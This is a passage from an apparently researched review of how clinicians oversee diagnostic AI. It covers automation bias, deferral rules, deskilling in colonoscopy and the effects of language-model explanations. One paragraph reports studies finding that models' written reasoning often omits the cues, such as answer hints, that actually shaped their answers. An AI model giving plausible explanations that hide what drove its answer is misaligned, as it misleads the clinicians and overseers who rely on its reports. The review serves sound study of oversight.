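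The AI's false alarms did not cause similar harm. On the 14 mammograms where it marked something harmless, the share that readers correctly judged normal rose from 21 to 39 percent. Having seen the images before may have helped them, but it would not explain why they found fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. Radiologists can examine a false mark and reject it, but they have no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that AI support improved radiologists' accuracy and led them to spend more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI has marked the cancer, but it may also make a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

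Later studies with small samples also support Dratsch's finding that experience protects readers to some extent. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For very experienced readers, the number was 19 both with and without the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiologists in training who read breast images chose the right next step in 84.0 percent of cases when the risk estimate was correct and 67.3 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell mainly among those early in their training.

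Readers may also be more suspicious of a machine's opinion than a colleague's. In the double-reading experiment, where either an AI or a radiologist read first, the odds that the second reader would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Over-reliance can therefore also occur when both readers are human.

### Abstention as an algorithm

One way to reduce the harm from wrong suggestions is to have the AI abstain when it is not confident. The simplest method is to have it score each case between 0 and 1, label cases below a low cut-off normal and those above a high cut-off suspicious, and abstain on the rest. PRAIM's software used two such cut-offs, though radiologists also read the cases on which it was confident.

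A confidence threshold does not account for how accurate the clinicians are. The AI may be unsure about a case that clinicians find even harder, or fairly sure about one that they would almost always get right. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues propose CoDoC, a system that learns from the errors of both the AI and the clinicians. It uses the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the correct diagnosis for each past case to estimate how reliable the AI and the clinicians are at each score. For each new case, CoDoC then either accepts the AI's answer or passes the case to the clinicians.

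A simplified version of such a rule passes a case with score s to the clinicians when

c × m_H(s) + f_H(s) < c × m_AI(s) + f_AI(s)

Here m is the number of cancers missed among past cases with that score, and f is the number of false alarms. H stands for the clinicians, and c is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed cancer.

The table shows an invented set of 1,000 past cases, 60 of them cancers. The AI classifies a case as normal if its score is below 0.5 and as cancer otherwise.

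| AI score | Cases | Cancers | AI: missed | AI: false alarms | Clinician: missed | Clinician: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 600 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 250 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 100 | 12 | 0 | 88 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.8 and above | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

Adding up the errors of whoever decides in each row gives the result of any arrangement:

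| Cases the AI decides | Missed cancers | False alarms | All errors | Cases left to the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 58 | 70 | 1,000 |
| All | 8 | 98 | 106 | 0 |
| Below 0.2, and 0.8 and above | 7 | 45 | 52 | 350 |
| Below 0.5, and 0.8 and above | 11 | 25 | 36 | 100 |

Raising the low cut-off from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces total errors from 52 to 36 and saves the clinician 250 readings. A developer who tuned the threshold for overall accuracy would therefore choose 0.5, but this raises missed cancers from 7 to 11.

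The learned rule makes this choice explicit through c, the weight of a missed cancer relative to a false alarm. For scores between 0.2 and 0.5, the AI's errors total 6c and the clinician's total 2c + 20. If c is 1, the totals are 6 and 22, and the AI decides. If c is 10, they are 60 and 40, and the case goes to the clinician. The result also depends on which clinicians' errors went into the table. With less skilled clinicians, who missed 5 of these 6 cancers, the clinician total at c = 10 would be 70, and the AI would decide. A hospital that adopted a rule learned elsewhere would therefore need to check it against its own staff.

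On past cases from British breast screening, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25 percent compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66 percent. Google DeepMind (2023) describes this as a "hypothetical medical setting", and no radiologist received a case from CoDoC during the test.

### Simulated clinicians

Most evaluations of abstention take the decisions that clinicians and an AI made separately on the same cases, then calculate what would have happened if the AI had decided some and the clinicians the rest. The invented example also does this, taking the clinician's errors straight from the table. PRAIM's researchers used a similar calculation to estimate that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the number of readings would have fallen by 57 percent and detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without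 AI.

Such calculations assume that clinicians decide the cases an AI passes to them as they would have without the AI. That may be wrong, because clinicians who know the AI abstained have extra information about the case, or may think they do.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They are largely the same group whose earlier trial found that heat maps gave little protection against biased models. In the new study, 259 clinicians from nine US states each treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients. For each case, they decided separately whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for the lung disease COPD. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

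Every clinician decided the first three cases alone. For the other six, the researchers randomly chose 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to be wrong, but still saw the AI's other predictions for the same patient. Before continuing, they had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

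The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was mostly wrong.

| | Clinician alone | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, and abstention reduced that loss to 7 points. The 7-point difference between abstention and working alone was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues compared each arrangement with clinicians working alone, and they do not report whether the 5-point improvement from abstention was significant.

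Abstention eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments. It did not reduce missed treatments, which were as common as when the wrong prediction was shown and significantly more common than when clinicians worked alone. This is worrying because delaying antibiotics for someone with a severe infection can be more dangerous than giving them to someone who does not need them.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction about pneumonia as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had just confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. Under either explanation, the problem would mainly affect systems that give several predictions at once and withhold some of them. Abstention did reduce the harm from wrong predictions in an earlier experiment on wildlife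 conservation, where the AI either gave its answer or gave none. The Michigan results may therefore not apply to mammography, where the AI usually gives a single answer.

The order of the cases may also explain the rise in missed treatments. Clinicians always worked alone on the first three cases, and no group worked without AI throughout. If clinicians grew tired or careless, missed treatments would have risen in both groups, as they did. Fatigue would not explain why unneeded treatments rose only among those who saw the wrong predictions. But the study would need a third group without AI to show how much of the rise in missed treatments was due to abstention.

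### A rule that knew the answers

The researchers withheld 28 of the AI's 135 predictions. They chose which ones to withhold using each patient's correct diagnoses, which they already knew, rather than a real abstention algorithm. They added some noise to make the rule less perfect, so about 11 percent of the withheld predictions were correct.

This was a sensible way to study how clinicians react to abstention, because the results do not depend on the faults of a particular algorithm. But it probably overstates how well abstention would work in a hospital. A real system would have to decide when to abstain without access to the correct diagnosis, using signs such as the AI's confidence, so it would show some confident mistakes and withhold correct advice more often.

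Clinicians' reactions also varied by role and experience. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were correct 66 percent of the time alone, 48 percent with wrong predictions and 61 percent with abstention. Physicians' accuracy fell from 62 percent alone to 52 percent with wrong predictions, and recovered only to 54 percent with abstention. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, the share of missed treatments rose from 30 percent alone to 43 percent with abstention. Among the 78 who had used one, it rose only from 35 to 37 percent.

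This could mean that clinicians learn from experience not to infer anything from the AI's abstention, in which case training might reduce the problem. However, the experiment was too small to compare these groups reliably, and the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more likely to be physicians. Clinicians in every group rated cases as somewhat harder when the AI abstained than when they worked alone.

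## Colonoscopy and whether AI use erodes doctors' skill

Triage, double reading and abstention all leave some cases to clinicians, so these safeguards protect patients only while clinicians can still find what the AI misses. If using AI weakens that ability, an effect researchers call deskilling, human oversight becomes less effective the longer a hospital uses AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about deskilling. The best clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors already had a standard measure of how well they search.

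### A box around the polyp

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, which are polyps (growths on the lining) that can turn into cancer. When patients have two examinations in a row, the first misses about a quarter of the adenomas.

Computer-aided detection software analyses the live colonoscopy video, draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and sometimes plays a sound. The doctor then decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. The box shows where to look but not why the software marked that area. The software also cannot detect polyps on parts of the lining that the camera never shows.

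The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so a patient with five counts the same as a patient with one. Doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who develop bowel cancer after an apparently clear examination.

Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, combined 48 randomised trials that included 38,986 patients. The three systems with the most reliable evidence of a benefit raised the adenoma detection rate by 15, 18 and 26 percent. The largest gain would raise a clinic's rate from 25 to 31.5 percent, or about one more patient with an adenoma found for every 15 examined.

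Some trials found little or no benefit. In German private practices, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports detection rates of 34.5 percent with AI and 32.9 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the extra adenomas that AI finds are also very small. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

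### Detection on the days without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who had been using AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial in which the date of each examination determined whether it was used. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months afterwards. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to AI.

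The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent of 795 patients to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

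The drop was very uneven:

| Centre | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, with AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Without centre 3, the fall in the rate, from 24.7 to 20.2 percent, is no longer statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the weaker centres had less room to get worse, but acknowledge that the large falls may be regression to the mean. A centre whose rate is unusually high in one quarter, partly through luck, will usually have a lower rate in the next.

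### Busier clinics and different patients

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The largest known change was in workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection times.

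The patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower the detection rate because older people have far more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they adjusted for age and that two other changes, more men and more sedation, should have raised the rate. However, they adjusted for age only by dividing patients into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients.

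They also defend the short study period, arguing that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. That is a fair answer to the worry about a gradual trend, but it also makes it harder to believe that the same doctors lost in those few months a skill built over decades.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, higher than on days without AI but lower than before the clinics began using the software. This could mean that the doctors got worse at searching on their own and the software made up for about half of the loss. It could also mean that busier clinics and younger patients lowered the rate on all days, and the software helped as it usually does.

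If the first reading is right, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. Doctors in many of these trials do some examinations with the software and some without, so using it could make them perform worse in the unassisted examinations used for comparison. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility. In a published reply to letters about the study, they call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials designed to test the effect.

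### Studies that found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one clinical study, the Polish one. Two other clinical studies found no loss of skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because this measure did not require laboratory results. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

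| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That rules out a loss as large as the main Polish estimate of 0.69, but a smaller loss remains possible.

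The experienced doctors may also have had little reason to rely on the software, because it did not improve their results while they used it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

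Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were highly experienced.

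### Lost skill, missing skill and lapsed attention

A doctor may do worse without AI for several reasons, which call for different remedies. An experienced doctor may lose a skill from lack of practice. A trainee who always has the software may never learn the skill. And a doctor who can still find polyps may search less carefully because they have come to expect the software to draw a box around them.

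Lapsed attention should recover soon after the AI is permanently removed, whereas a lost skill should return only with practice. The Polish study doesn't show which occurred, because it tested doctors only while they were still using the software on other days. If the effect is real, lapsed attention seems the better explanation, because the doctors had used the software for three months at most and were still practising without it in 47 percent of their colonoscopies.

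Other research suggests that computer support can change doctors' attention. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* reports on 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9 percent of their first three patients of the day but 39.9 percent of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40 percent all day. Doctors may have grown tired of the alerts and stopped responding to them, which would be a change within hours and not a loss of skill.

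Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, which would explain why they found no loss after removing the software. Their results fit that idea but do not confirm it. They never tested the doctors without AI during the months when the doctors were using it, so they cannot tell whether performance without AI dropped during that time.

The software might also distract doctors from more serious growths while it is on. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that these cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference, so the groups of patients probably differed. That explanation is more likely,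 because a doctor distracted by small polyps would probably miss other small or subtle growths first.

There is even less evidence on whether trainees fail to acquire the skill. AI clearly helps them while it is on. In a Hong Kong trial of doctors in training, the detection rate was 58 percent with AI and 45 percent without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better than those who had not. A box on the screen could plausibly teach a beginner what a subtle polyp looks like, much as a supervisor pointing at it would. But with only six doctors, the difference could easily be due to who was in each group. The Japanese study left out novices, and even the less experienced Norwegians had already done at least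 100 colonoscopies at the start.

Evidence from outside medicine is less encouraging. Lenharo describes a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill people need to check an AI's work. But an assistant that writes code does much more of the work than software that draws a box on a screen, so the result may not apply to colonoscopy.

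### Whether the skill is worth keeping

Some hospital leaders think medicine can do without certain skills. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, who once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic techniques would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the newer techniques improved until surgeons could deal with many complications without opening the abdomen.

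Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, are more cautious. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors leave some of the searching to the software and spend more effort on exposing the whole lining and judging what they find. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

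The comparison with surgery applies to techniques that can handle their own failures, which a polyp detector cannot do because it gives no sign when it misses a polyp. As long as hospitals rely on doctors to find the polyps it misses, doctors need to be able to search without on-screen boxes marking suspected polyps, even when the software is working normally.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

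The most common proposal is regular practice with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for all doctors, and another letter about the Polish study recommends it for trainees. No trial has tested it. Doctors in both Poland and Japan regularly worked without AI, but detection without it fell in Poland and held steady in Japan, so practice alone may not be enough. If the problem is lapsed attention, a doctor could practice often and still search less carefully when the AI is off.

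Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, which would show a decline that a combined figure might hide. A hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The Polish doctors averaged 42 such colonoscopies each before the software arrived and 34 afterwards. A large department could therefore detect a fall of that size fairly soon, but it would take years to detect one in an individual doctor.

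Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, recommend that trainees gain basic competence in standard endoscopy before using AI. This is the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, based on a formal survey of expert opinion. Pedersen and colleagues, by contrast, would give the software to trainees and early-career doctors first, because these groups gain the most from it. The two recommendations are compatible if trainees first reach a set standard without AI, but nobody has established what that standard should be.

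Deciding before seeing the AI's answer would make doctors practise on every case. Budzyń and colleagues list such "cognitive forcing" among the remedies to study. The experiments with skin images and X-rays of dogs tested how the order affected decisions at the time, but did not follow participants to see whether they kept their skills. The method suits a still image better than a colonoscopy, where the camera moves on within seconds. Software could delay the box briefly, but the polyp might be out of view by then.

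Budzyń and colleagues mention explainable AI as a possible protection against deskilling, and van de Sande and colleagues want displays to show uncertainty and the visual basis for each alert. None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether explanations preserve or weaken skill. An explanation that described a polyp's surface pattern might teach a trainee to recognise it, but might also give an experienced doctor less reason to examine the polyp closely. Researchers could find out by randomly giving trainees either plain boxes or boxes with explanations for several months, then testing all of them without AI. Mori told Lenharo in 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

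## Written explanations from language models

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can suggest a diagnosis and explain it in full sentences. They build text piece by piece, adding words likely to follow the patient's details, the user's instructions and what they have already written. Unlike a feature attribution, a written explanation is more output from the same model, and nothing in the process checks which findings led to the diagnosis.

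A language model's written explanation can cite the right findings even when they had little effect on its answer. Suppose a model suggests pneumonia mainly because the referring doctor's note mentioned it. The model can write that the fever, the cough and a shadow on the X-ray point to pneumonia. All of that may be true, but a reader could not tell from the explanation that the model would have given the same answer without the shadow.

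Researchers test whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models a set of example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only 25 percent of the time. Neither experiment concerned clinical decisions, but both show that a model can give a plausible explanation that omits what influenced its answer.

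In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI. The advice came with a written explanation, a visual one, both or neither. The written explanations led participants to rely on the AI too much. When the AI was wrong, explanations that contained correct information misled participants into agreeing with it.

### Bare answers, lists and step-by-step reasons

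Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three kinds of written advice. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, making 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis.

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The first was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second was a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each. The third was a single diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation, known as chain of thought.

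Radiologists who received step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95 percent interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only an answer (0.3 to 14.2). Compared with no AI, answers alone raised accuracy by 5.0 points and lists raised it by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right answers followed | Wrong answers overridden |
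|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 81–90% | 69–75% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 20–37% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 70% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct. When given step-by-step reasons, radiologists followed correct answers slightly more often if the explanation contained mistakes (94.0 percent) than if it did not (90.8 percent). This does not suggest that they examined the reasons closely.

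Radiologists overrode about 70 percent of GPT-4's wrong answers whether it gave step-by-step reasons or only an answer, so the reasons did not make them better at rejecting errors. The clearer difference was that radiologists accepted more of the right answers when they saw the reasons. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, which is true in comparison with the lists but not with bare answers.

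Radiologists who overrode a wrong answer also did not always find the right one. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so those given step-by-step reasons must have averaged below 80 percent. Since they followed at least 90.8 percent of its right answers, they could have found the correct diagnosis in at most about 37 percent of the cases it got wrong.

Some of the benefit came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasons, 15 when it gave bare answers, and 13 when it gave lists, counting only the first item on each list. Step-by-step reasons beat bare answers by 7.2 points, and the one extra right answer could account for up to about 4.5 of those points.

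The researchers tried to separate the two effects. After they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with bare answers. A second analysis included only cases where GPT-4's output was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists scored 94.0 percent on these cases with step-by-step reasons, 89.6 percent with bare answers and 95.8 percent with lists, and step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. This analysis leaves out the cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer, and so few cases remain that it could easily miss a real benefit.

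Lists were clearly the worst of the three kinds of advice for catching errors, even though the right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of other possibilities. The ranking may also matter, since radiologists often gave the first item as their answer. The radiologists still rated the three kinds of advice about equally helpful.

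### When explanations help on average and still hide errors

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured separately the effects of explaining right advice and wrong advice. They asked 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, to choose the best drug for each of 15 patients described in exam questions. Students divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, then did so again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. About half also saw the model's explanation. The table shows the average share of points students gave the correct drug after seeing the advice.

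| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

GPT-4o was right 73 percent of the time, so the net effect of explanations was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points

If students reacted the same way regardless of the AI's accuracy, p, the gain and loss would cancel out when 6.3p = 4.9(1 − p), which gives p = 4.9 ÷ 11.2, or about 44 percent. A hospital is unlikely to use a less accurate system, so a test of average accuracy would nearly always favour these explanations.

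The harm was greatest when students' first choice was correct and the AI was wrong. These students ended up giving the correct drug 35.7 percent of their points without an explanation and 21.3 percent with one. Human oversight should work best in these cases. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers after wrong advice.

Khanna and colleagues explain this with a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

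odds after advice = odds before × μ ÷ [(1 − μ)/4] × e^(λq)

The odds are the odds that the AI's recommended drug is correct, μ is the AI's accuracy, and 4 is the number of other drugs. The last term is the additional influence of the explanation, where q is how convincing the explanation seems and λ is how easily the student is persuaded.

Suppose a student gives the recommended drug 20 points out of 100, or odds of 0.25. With μ at 0.73, the advice alone multiplies the odds by 10.8 and raises the probability to 73 percent. If the explanation doubles the odds again, the probability becomes 84 percent, whether or not the drug is correct. The researchers argue that a language model writes equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers because it cannot distinguish between them. This is an assumption of their model, and the students' choices do not test it directly.

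Half of the students saw the AI's two top choices with percentages, such as 70 percent for one drug and 30 percent for another. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered these students' scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty increased the harm, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Among students who saw explanations of wrong advice, those shown percentages gave the correct drug a larger share of their points (11.6 percent) than those shown a single recommendation (7.3 percent).

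The paper's financial estimates are unreliable. It values explanations for everyone at $1.82 billion a year, assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses and a cost of $11,000 per error. But 3.3 percent of 500 million, multiplied by $11,000, is about $182 billion, a hundred times as much. Either figure would also hold only if exam answers from students at one medical school represented medical practice worldwide.

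The paper also estimates that explaining advice only to less competent users would improve accuracy 43 percent more than explaining it to everyone. This estimate appears to apply the 4.7-point gain among the half who would receive explanations to all users. Averaged over all users, the gain would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from giving everyone explanations. Selective explanation may still protect patients from some errors, but these figures do not show that it would improve average accuracy more than explaining advice to everyone.

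### Doctors working with a chatbot

Access to an accurate language model does not necessarily make doctors more accurate. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases in late 2023. A random half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final diagnosis and their proposed next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

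GPT-4 working alone scored 92 percent with instructions the researchers had carefully developed. The physicians wrote their own, so better instructions might have helped them, but it is also possible that the physicians ignored good suggestions.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring to test a version of GPT-4 set up to work with a physician. The AI and the physician were supposed to analyse the case independently. The software then produced a table of where they agreed and disagreed, with brief comments for and against each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 70 physicians either to see the AI's analysis before answering or to answer first and then revise.

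| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The order made no significant difference to the overall score, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95 percent interval 1.1 to 16).

The 75 percent baseline comes from the same physicians' first answers, not from a separate group without AI, so some of their improvement could have come from looking at the case again. After seeing the AI's analysis, they improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The overall scores combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so they do not show whether the AI's comments helped physicians catch its errors.

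Physicians who answered first also influenced the AI. The AI was instructed to disregard their answers, but in a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. An AI that borrows from the physician's answer is less likely to catch the physician's mistakes. If its explanation mentions only the patient's symptoms, the physician will not know that it borrowed. Developers could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

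Written reasons did help one physician catch a mistake. The AI's explanation listed a fever, and the physician pointed out that the patient's recorded temperature was only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C). A doctor can easily check a statement like this against the record, but it is much harder to judge whether a list of accurate findings supports the diagnosis.

### Planted errors and a second AI's warning

In two randomised trials, researchers planted errors in a language model's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. One group's recommendations had no planted errors, and the other's had serious errors planted in three of the six cases.

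According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants consulted the AI. The group given planted errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice helping the other group. It still shows that physicians with 20 hours of training could not make up for bad advice, even though they were free to ignore it.

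*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a possible remedy with 72 trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9).

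Unlike a persuasive explanation, the traffic light shows physicians which recommendations to doubt. But other models may detect planted errors more easily than the mistakes a model makes by itself. Models trained on similar text may share some of those mistakes, so the light could be green for a wrong recommendation. A trial using a model's natural errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

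### Live care in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for serious ones, with written advice that the officer can accept or ignore.

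The tool comments on a decision the officer has already begun to make, so the officer does not start from the AI's answer. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

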